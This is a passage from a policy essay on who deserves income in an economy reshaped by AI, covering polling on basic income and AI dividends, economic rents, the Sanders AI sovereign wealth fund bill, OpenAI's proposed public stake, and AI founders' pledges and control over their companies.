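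The other half of the respondents first read a short text about how computers, email and smartphones had helped graduates and hurt other workers. They penalized people for having a degree by 2.6 points more than the first half did. The text made them more likely to think that graduates had gained most from this technology, but it hardly changed their views on how easily graduates find jobs. This counts slightly against the explanation based on need, since a person can gain from technology and still have trouble finding work after a layoff.

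Diessner and colleagues left AI out of the text because researchers do not yet agree on how it affects jobs. But AI makes the result more important, because it can take over claims handling and translation before it can repair lifts, so many people who lose income to it will have degrees. Nearly 37 percent of unemployed Americans had a four-year degree at the start of 2026, the highest share on record. If voters keep assuming that graduates can support themselves, they will be slow to help Ruth.

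If need explains the penalty, the penalty should shrink as people see more graduates struggling. Diessner and colleagues think generative AI might have this effect over time, but expect beliefs about who gains from technology to change slowly. The text in their experiment changed the penalty by only about a quarter, and most participants already believed its claim. News that contradicts people's beliefs could have a larger effect, but only if they accept it.

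A basic income would at least spare Ruth this comparison, because she would receive the same amount as a worker without a degree. But respondents did not choose between paying everyone and paying one person, so the experiment can't show whether they would want to spare her.

### Basic income in the polls

The largest recent survey of policies for an AI economy is *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), in which the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP) tested 79 policies with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then had to either support or oppose it. Net support is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against.

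Sixty-one of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents. The dozen most popular all scored about 40 points or more, so at least 70 percent of people supported them. Policies on jobs and training did much better than policies in the other three areas (taxation, income support and ownership). A basic income would count as income support.

Mentioning AI does not seem to have made policies more popular. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support, which implies that 30 of the 31 that did not mention it also had majority support. The policies that did not mention AI were ordinary economic proposals that CSAIP included for comparison, and people may have been more familiar with them.

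CSAIP helps to develop policies like the ones it tests. In *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*, one of its founders hopes it will produce a set of popular ideas that the group and its allies can lobby Congress to adopt. The founding team includes the pollster David Shor and a veteran of the Obama and Biden administrations. Such an organisation might well choose policies and wording that make the public look eager for action. CSAIP reduces that risk by including the case against each policy, and it warns that a popular policy may not be effective.

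In a poll Data for Progress published in July 2026, 74 percent of voters supported taxing AI companies to train displaced workers, and the same share supported taxing them to create jobs. Support was 70 percent when the tax would expand unemployment insurance and 59 percent when it would pay for a universal basic income. Because the tax was the same each time, the 15-point gap between training and basic income reflects views about how to spend the money rather than views about AI companies. We would expect such a gap from Fong and Poutvaara's finding that beliefs about the rich and beliefs about the poor mostly affect different policies.

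Training may be popular partly because it meets the criteria people use to judge who deserves help. It goes to people who have lost their work, and they have to do something in return. But it may help them less than voters assume, particularly if AI can do the job they train for by the time they finish.

Universal payments did much better when a survey asked a different question. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,000 adults chose all the policies they wanted from a list. About 40 percent chose a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay an "AI dividend" to all Americans. About 37 percent chose free retraining and 36 percent easier access to unemployment benefits, so the three were nearly tied. The word "dividend" may have helped, because shareholders aren't expected to work for their dividends. But the survey offered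 retraining to all workers, including those with secure jobs, which may have made it less attractive than help for people who had lost theirs.

Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that Americans prefer a jobs guarantee to a basic income as a response to job loss, because they value work. Yet when asked who should own robots and AI systems, respondents most often said that every citizen should own an equal share. These preferences are compatible if people object to unearned income only when it replaces a job.

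Arguments for basic income can also change opinions without claiming that anyone has earned it. *Basic Income Is More Than a Left-versus-Right Debate* (Mureithi, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,024 American adults for the Basic Income Earth Network, which promotes basic income. People who valued equality became more supportive after reading that a basic income would give everyone a fairer chance. This held for Democrats, independents and Republicans, though only ten of the Republicans valued equality strongly. An argument that basic income would help traditional families with a single earner did not reliably persuade people who cared about such families.

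A basic income may not become policy even if most people support it. Most people in Catalonia favour one, but according to Social Policy Blog's *Why Basic Income Support Lacks Political Power in Catalonia* (2026), it has no strong political coalition behind it because the people who need it most have the fewest means to organise. This could change if lawyers and programmers lose income to AI, since they are better at organising, though voters are less inclined to help them.

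### What AI company leaders propose

Some of the best-known supporters of payments for everyone run AI companies, and they disagree about what would justify the money.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI and Tesla, told the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023 that a point would come when nobody needed a job. People would then have a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. Musk's prediction depends on abundance. If machines can make plenty of everything, nobody has to deserve a share, just as nobody has to deserve air. David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century, arguing that rules about property would be useless if nature supplied everything people wanted. But some things would stay scarce, such as houses by the sea, and people would still need a way to decide who gets them. Nor would the goods that machines make reach everyone automatically. Nieswandt points out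 that if the machines are private property, the public still has to tax their owners or take over the machines.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at first supported cash payments and helped to fund a study in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. The researchers reported in 2024 that recipients had worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. This small reduction offers little support for the worry in the title of AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026). But Nieswandt notes that all such trials share a problem, because few people will give up a job for a payment they know will end.

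Altman later moved towards giving people ownership. His essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed that large companies give a fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year. The fund would also collect a tax on land, and it would pay every adult citizen in cash and shares. In 2024 he suggested that everyone might receive a portion of an AI system's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* notes that OpenAI has since proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies.

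Ownership changes the moral status of the payment. In Nieswandt's terms, Vera would live on her own property instead of a donation, and she would have no more need to justify her income than any other shareholder. Giving people computing power might also appeal to meritocrats, because everyone would start with the same amount and could earn more by using it well. Vera might use hers to run a small translation business, while a neighbour might sell his. But most people would probably sell theirs, which would leave them with a basic income that rose and fell with the price of computing. Taxpayers who remember where the shares came from might also still see them as a handout.

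Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put more emphasis on taxes. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suspected that a large basic income would be only a small part of the answer. In May 2025 he suggested that perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of an AI model could go to the government for redistribution, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he favoured progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies.

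A 3 percent tax on AI companies' revenues would pay for very little at first. If those revenues were $100 billion a year, the tax would raise $3 billion, or about $11 for each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. To raise that much at 3 percent, AI companies would need revenues of more than $100 trillion, over three times the size of the US economy.

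Of the three proposals, tax-funded support is closest to the UBI-after-work argument. Under it, AI profits belong to the companies and their owners until the government takes a share in tax, and other people receive support because they need it and are not to blame for losing their work. Vera would have a good claim by those standards, but her support would depend on future voters still agreeing.

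In the 2024 essay, Amodei also speculated about an economy in which income would again depend on what people deserve. AI systems would run the economy and give people resources as rewards, using judgement ultimately derived from human values to decide what to reward. He did not say what people would have to do to deserve a reward.

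## Who has a claim to the profits of AI companies

Whether a payment to Vera is a gift or a debt depends on who has a claim to the money that funds it. If the owners of AI companies deserve all of their profits, a government that shares them out is giving away other people's money. If the owners deserve only some of the profits, someone else may have a claim to the rest, but showing who requires a further argument.

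### The parts of an AI company's profit

Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $10 billion a year. Its investors put in $10 billion when they expected one in five such companies to succeed and the other four to lose everything. Backing all five cost $50 billion, so investors who wanted an average return of 10 percent a year needed the one success to earn $5 billion a year. That $5 billion is the reward for invention and risk rather than rent, because nobody would have built the company without the prospect of earning it.

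The other $5 billion is rent. Suppose the company earns $2 billion of it because it bought chips before a shortage and now sells computing power at a much higher price. High prices may lead manufacturers to build more chip factories, but the company's gain on chips it already owns doesn't increase the supply. The remaining $3 billion comes from market power. Customers have built software around the company's model and would have to spend a lot to switch, so the company can charge more than it could if switching were cheap.

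Scarce talent creates rent too, but often for employees rather than shareholders. In *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?*, Mulligan (2018) imagines a worker called Jones who is exceptionally good at making widgets. A firm hires Jones for the lowest wage he will accept and makes a profit, until rival firms bid up his pay and the rent goes to him instead. If an AI researcher would do her job for $1 million a year but competing companies push her pay to $10 million, $9 million of it is rent when the industry is considered as a whole. However, no single company could hire her for less, because another would outbid it.

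The value of public research and other people's writing is harder to estimate. The company would have no product or profit without them, but it would also have none without its engineers. Its rivals can read the same research and much of the same writing for free, so competition should pass most of the benefit to customers through lower prices. Free knowledge raises a company's profit only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, keeps rivals from using it as well.

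Payments to authors could also be rent. If the company paid Vera for translations she published in 2010, the money would not be needed to produce them, because they already exist. But she did the work, so she may deserve the payment even though it is rent by the usual definition.

### Mulligan's case against rents

Mulligan thinks people deserve income for what they contribute to the economy. A rent doesn't lead anyone to work or invest more, and only changes who gets the output. He concludes that people don't deserve their rents and that it would not be unjust for the government to take them.

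Whether someone deserves a rent is easiest to judge when the rent has nothing to do with their contribution. Mulligan cites research that found good-looking workers earned about 5 percent more than average-looking ones, and plain workers about 9 percent less. A surgeon doesn't deserve a higher wage than an equally skilled colleague for being better looking.

The cases closest to AI are harder, because the person who gets the rent has contributed something. Mulligan describes a chief executive who, on a whim, spends all his company's cash on oil. An earthquake then destroys oil facilities, and prices soar. As a result, a more careful rival has to close, while the reckless executive's company prospers. He made a real contribution, since the company's customers would otherwise have gone without, but he hardly seems to deserve a reward for it.

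Mulligan considers a person's character and ability as well as their contribution. On this view, a founder who ordered far too many chips by mistake just before a shortage would deserve little of the resulting profit. One who foresaw the shortage would have a better claim, though it could be difficult to tell which of the two a real founder resembles.

Mulligan also discusses superstars such as Katy Perry. Many singers are almost as good as she is but earn almost nothing, because she can sell her songs everywhere at little extra cost. Mulligan thinks she deserves more than they do, in proportion to how much better she is, but not the part of her income that comes from market power. An AI company can also serve another million customers cheaply. If its model is slightly better than a rival's and it wins nearly all the customers, by this standard its owners would deserve only slightly more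 than the rival's owners.

Some rents result from deliberate attempts to keep others out. Mulligan's example is a firm that lobbies for licences its competitors would struggle to get. An AI company would earn this kind of rent if it persuaded the government to require tests that only large companies could afford, even if the tests also made AI safer.

### Which rents to take, and who should get them

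The most practical objection is that taking rents might also take the rewards that inventors need. Mulligan accepts that investors deserve what he calls quasi-rents, which look like rents but were needed to get the work done. A drug company with a patent can charge far more than it costs to make a pill, but it might never have developed the drug without that prospect. If the government looked only at the AI company's $10 billion profit, and not at the four companies that failed, it could easily overlook the risk investors took and mistake the whole profit for rent.

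Whether income counts as rent also depends on how else the research could have been funded. A reviewer pointed out to Mulligan that governments could fund drug development without patents, in which case some patent income would be rent. Mulligan admitted he was no longer sure what to think. The same doubt applies to AI. If a public laboratory could have built a similar model, the $5 billion was needed only because the government had left the work to private investors.

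Followers of Nozick would object that the owners can have a right to their profits without deserving them. Mulligan accepts that an executive who ruins a company can still be entitled to the pay in his contract, and would like firms to write better contracts. But improving the rules for future executives is different from taking money that someone has already received under the old ones. Mulligan's conclusion that the government may take rents depends on the claim that desert matters more than entitlement, which he assumes in the article without arguing for it.

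Mulligan reasons that because a rent adds nothing to output, it must leave someone else with less than they deserve. He thinks the government should pay whoever lost out, rather than pay everyone a basic income. With AI, the loser might be a small firm that has to pay too much to use a model. Vera has a weaker claim. Mulligan, like Mankiw, measures contribution by marginal product, and by that measure her work is now worth only the $15,000 she earns. She could claim something if the company trained its model on her translations without paying her, but not for losing her clients.

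### Knowledge that nobody alive created

Another argument, from Herbert Simon's *UBI and the Flat Tax* (2000), gives Vera a claim even if she never translated a page. Simon, who helped found AI research and won a Nobel prize in economics, thought that people in rich countries could claim to have earned about a fifth of their income, if they were very generous to themselves. He attributed the rest to belonging to a society with a huge store of knowledge, equipment and working institutions. A mechanic as skilled as Joan who works just as hard in a very poor country might earn a tenth of her pay. Simon suggested a flat tax of 70 percent on all income to fund the government and an equal payment to every resident.

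Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly developed the argument in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They relied partly on Robert Solow's finding that American output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949, with about seven-eighths of the increase coming from technical progress and the rest from additional capital. People in 1949 produced more mainly because they had inherited better methods, not because they worked twice as hard as their grandparents. Alperovitz and Daly argued that the public should receive much more of the income that this inheritance makes possible.

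Mulligan disputes this use of Solow's figure. Technical progress is the growth left over after economists have counted labour and capital, so it measures how much growth they can't explain. Mulligan argues that particular people invented the better methods and deserved a reward for it, even if nobody can now work out how much.

That answer works for living inventors, but many of the people who made AI possible, such as Alan Turing, are dead and can't collect a share of the profits. A person can deserve something only because of facts about that person, so neither an AI company's founders nor Vera deserves a reward for Turing's work. The argument weakens the founders' claim to deserve everything their company earns, but it doesn't show that anyone else deserves the money. To reach that conclusion, Alperovitz and Daly need another principle, for example that people should share equally in what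 nobody alive created.

The principle is plausible for land, because someone who fences off a field keeps everyone else out. But an engineer who uses Turing's work leaves just as much of it for others, so it isn't obvious that the engineer owes them anything. A supporter could reply that people have equal access to the ideas but not to the billions of dollars of chips needed to profit from them. This seems right, but the problem is then the unequal ownership of capital, which people could object to without appealing to the use of earlier ideas.

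The argument isn't specific to AI companies either. Joan couldn't repair a lift without two centuries of engineering, so if the public has a claim to most of an AI company's income, it also has a claim to most of her $70,000. Simon accepted this, which is why he proposed taxing everyone. One difference is that AI could let a company earn a great deal with very few workers, so less of its income would reflect the effort of living people. Another is that AI companies train their models on the work of living writers, but those writers could ask for payment for their own work, which is a different claim from an equal share in an inheritance.

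The knowledge used to build AI also comes from outside the United States, including from Turing, who was British, and from books and websites all over the world. If the claim rests on humanity's knowledge, a farmer in Kenya has as much of a claim as Vera. Americans could say that their taxes paid for much of the research and for the courts that protect the companies' property. That would justify a national claim, but only to the part of the profits that depends on American spending.

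### How much innovators keep

The founders of AI companies can reply that they already share most of what they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the benefit went to consumers, because competitors copied new products and prices fell. At that rate, the makers of an AI system worth $1 trillion to society over its lifetime would keep about $22 billion.

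This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks large profits must come at the public's expense. It also gives founders a better case for deserving their profits than the argument that their machines are productive, since somebody had to choose the research, persuade investors and do years of difficult work. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over many industries, and an AI company whose customers can't easily leave might keep much more than 2.2 percent.

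The estimate also compares a world with an innovation to one without it. For a company's founders, the right comparison may be with a world where someone else built the system a little later. Suppose the $1 trillion of benefits would arrive evenly over ten years, and a rival would have offered the same system six months later. The company then added only six months of benefits, or $50 billion. If its owners kept $22 billion, they would receive 44 percent of the benefits the company added.

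Economists apply the same test to the transcriber when they say her work is worth only what it would cost to replace her. If AI companies copy one another quickly, the test also reduces their founders' claims. A founder could object that credit should go to those who did the work, even if someone else would have done it, but the transcriber could make the same objection.

### The proposal to take half the stock

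US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on June 18. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from large AI models, data centres, computing equipment for AI or advanced robotics.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, each company would issue new shares to a public wealth fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and someone who had owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. The company would pay no cash. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

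A commission of seven people would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House of Representatives, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in an AI company. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but would need support from other shareholders to pass one.

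The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability as well as financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even when that hurt the company's finances, for example by voting to delay a profitable model because of safety concerns. The fund would therefore be partly a way to regulate AI, which could reduce the public's dividends.

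Sanders gives two justifications in the bill's findings, and they support different policies. One is that AI gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs and scientific research from many generations. This is the inheritance argument, but the bill would pay only Americans. The other is that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the work of writers, artists and others. If so, the people whose work was taken should get the most compensation. A chip manufacturer that never trained a model on anyone's writing should also owe much less than a company that did, but the bill would treat the two companies alike.

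### Where $1,000 a year would come from

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Newsday reports that Sanders wants it to pay out 5 percent a year, giving every American more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. Dividing the same money among everyone in the world would give each person a little over $40.

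The bill would let Congress spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, after costs, on direct payments or on things like health care, education and housing, so no one is promised $1,000. If Congress spent half the money on health care, the payment would fall to about $515.

The payment would also depend on share prices, and the $7 trillion estimate uses the prices of companies that don't yet have to give away half their stock. If the law made investors value these companies 30 percent less, the annual payment would fall to about $720.

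Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. The public's shares would earn the same dividends as everyone else's, so to pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay their other shareholders another $350 billion, or $700 billion in all. Companies that need their cash to build data centres would find that hard, and companies that make losses could not do it for long. In June, Fortune (2026) reported the objection that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable.

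Alaska's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, didn't have this problem because it started with cash from oil. Even so, its annual payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Schena (2026), who has studied such funds for nearly 20 years, warns in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that AI companies have uncertain prospects and asks what would happen if their shares lost value. Vera's payment would be least reliable in years when AI companies did badly, though more clients might also want a human translator in those years.

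### Property and investment

Critics also object that the bill would violate property rights and discourage investment, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* includes similar objections from Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator.

The property objection is strongest for people who bought their shares recently. Suppose Joan puts $10,000 of her retirement savings into an AI company. The share price already reflects the rents that investors expect the company to earn, so she has paid for them upfront and can expect only an ordinary return. The founder who sold her the shares has kept the value of those rents. If the company then has to issue the public as many new shares as already exist, Joan's investment falls to about $5,000, while the founder keeps the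 $10,000. A tax on past gains from selling shares would apply to the founder, but the bill contains no such tax.

The tax would also take half of every company, whether or not half of its profit was rent. In the example of the company making $10 billion a year, the fund's half would happen to match the $5 billion of rent. If the company made only $6 billion, its private owners would keep $3 billion, less than the $5 billion they needed to justify the risk. If it made $50 billion, they would keep $25 billion, most of it rent.

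A one-time tax on companies that already exist can't discourage investments that people have already made. But the bill would also apply to new companies once they passed $200 million in revenue, and existing companies would have to give the fund a matching share for every new share they issued. This would make it much more expensive to raise money. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the tax, so the fund and the private owners each have $50 billion. It then sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. The fund would still own half the company, and the new investors would own $10 billion of it. The old private owners would break even only if the company's value rose to $120 billion, so the $10 billion data centre would have to add $20 billion in value.

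Sanders could answer that AI companies are racing to build too quickly, so slower investment would be an advantage. Someone who worries about safety might agree. But he couldn't consistently give this answer and also promise dividends from companies that keep growing.

The public would also gain from market power, since it would own half of each company that could overcharge. If they did, customers would pay higher prices and get part of the money back as dividends. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies, but an owner of half of every competitor has less reason to want them to compete hard on price.

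### OpenAI's voluntary fund

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a 13-page paper on economic policy. The fund could invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the Free Press Journal. OpenAI (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page about the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*.

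The plan became more specific in the summer. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman told Sanders in a private meeting that he also wanted the public to own part of AI companies but could not support 50 percent. In July, news broke that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values this stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation in March. A 5 percent return on the stake would pay each American about $6 a year. OpenAI hoped that other AI companies would give similar stakes, but there was no sign that they had agreed.

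Sanders argues that the public already has a right to half of the companies, while OpenAI would donate a 5 percent stake. If the shares are a gift, the company can decide how much to give and when, and it can ask for goodwill in return. But a gift avoids the property objection, and it would be much less likely to frighten investors, since existing shareholders could weigh that loss against the political support it might bring.

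A government that owns shares also has a reason to protect their value. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that, as a shareholder, the administration would have a financial interest when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The same problem would arise under the Sanders bill, with a stake ten times as large. However, the bill gives that stake to a commission that must promote public safety, and bans the commission's members from owning AI shares.

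Neither proposal has got far. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the Sanders bill and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then. Axios described the talks about OpenAI's stake as "very preliminary" in July, and no final terms had emerged. Schena notes that President Trump suggested a national wealth fund in February 2025 but has made little progress on it. The administration has instead bought stakes in individual companies, such as Intel, and the income from them goes to the government with no set purpose.

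### A popular idea on the day it appeared

The public seems much keener than Congress. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Half read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 69 percent of them supported it. The other half read that Bernie Sanders had, and 64 percent supported it.

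Each half had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 5-point difference could be chance. The name had a larger effect on Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) puts their support at 59 percent without Sanders's name and 48 percent with it. Both figures are surprisingly high for a policy that would transfer trillions of dollars from private owners.

But only 21 percent strongly supported the unnamed senator's proposal, while 48 percent somewhat supported it. The survey began on the day Sanders introduced the bill, so most respondents had probably never heard an argument against it. They also couldn't answer that they weren't sure. When the same survey offered that option in a question about whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes, 35 percent chose it. CSAIP's survey, which gave people arguments on both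 sides, is a better guide to how opinions hold up in a debate.

The question also doesn't show why people supported the proposal. They might think AI companies don't deserve their profits, or they might just want some of the money. They might also want the public to have more control, since 43 percent thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies. Self-interest doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because 63 percent said AI companies had made no difference to their finances. A better survey would vary the reason for a company's profits, for example by describing one company that made a breakthrough and another that happened to own scarce chips. If people cared about whether profits were deserved, they would want to take more from the second company.

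### Giving a fortune away

Some founders plan to give away most of their wealth even though no law requires it. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80 percent of theirs. In January, Fortune (2026) cited Forbes estimates that several of the founders were worth $3.7 billion each. At that value, a founder who kept the pledge would have $740 million left, which Joan would need more than 10,000 years to earn. Dario Amodei has written that wealthy people have an obligation to help reduce inequality.

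The pledge may do a lot of good, but it doesn't settle whether the founders deserved the money. If they did, they would have deserved it without giving any away. Otherwise, they are choosing who benefits from money that others may have a better claim to. Suppose the nephew with the transcription servers finds that his aunt owed half of her profits to a business partner. Giving that half to a hospital wouldn't repay the partner, however much the hospital needs it.

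Giving can still weaken some objections to large fortunes. Someone who objects because the owners live in luxury while others go without will object much less if the owners give most of the money to people in need. But giving may not satisfy someone who objects to a few people having so much power over others, because large donors decide which diseases researchers study or which causes get attention. A tax would raise money for the same purposes but let voters and their representatives choose among them. Amodei also supports progressive taxes, so the pledge is not meant to replace them.

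Giving may not make large fortunes much more acceptable to the public either, since only the poor participants in Brunetti and colleagues' experiment rewarded donations.

The founders would also keep control of the company after giving the money away. Before Anthropic filed to go public, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained that extra votes can let founders stay in charge while owning little of the stock. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* described the final arrangement in October. A separate trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. The founders' own company holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything else, and giving away their other shares doesn't change that.

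Other technology companies also separate voting power from claims to profits, though usually less completely. Elon Musk has a claim to about 42 percent of SpaceX's cash flows and controls more than 80 percent of its votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), so he would lose a lot of money if SpaceX did badly. Anthropic's founders would have less at stake financially once they had given away most of their shares. That might make them more willing to put safety ahead of profit, but it would also remove one of the usual reasons to trust the people in control to look after the other owners' money.

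A defence of this control has to rest on how well the founders will use it, because deserving income from a company doesn't include a right to run it. They could argue that shareholders who wanted quick profits would push Anthropic to release dangerous models. Sanders's commission would have a similar purpose, but its members would serve five-year terms and need the Senate's approval. The founders' control has no fixed term and ends only when the number of founders in their holding company has been below three for 90 days.
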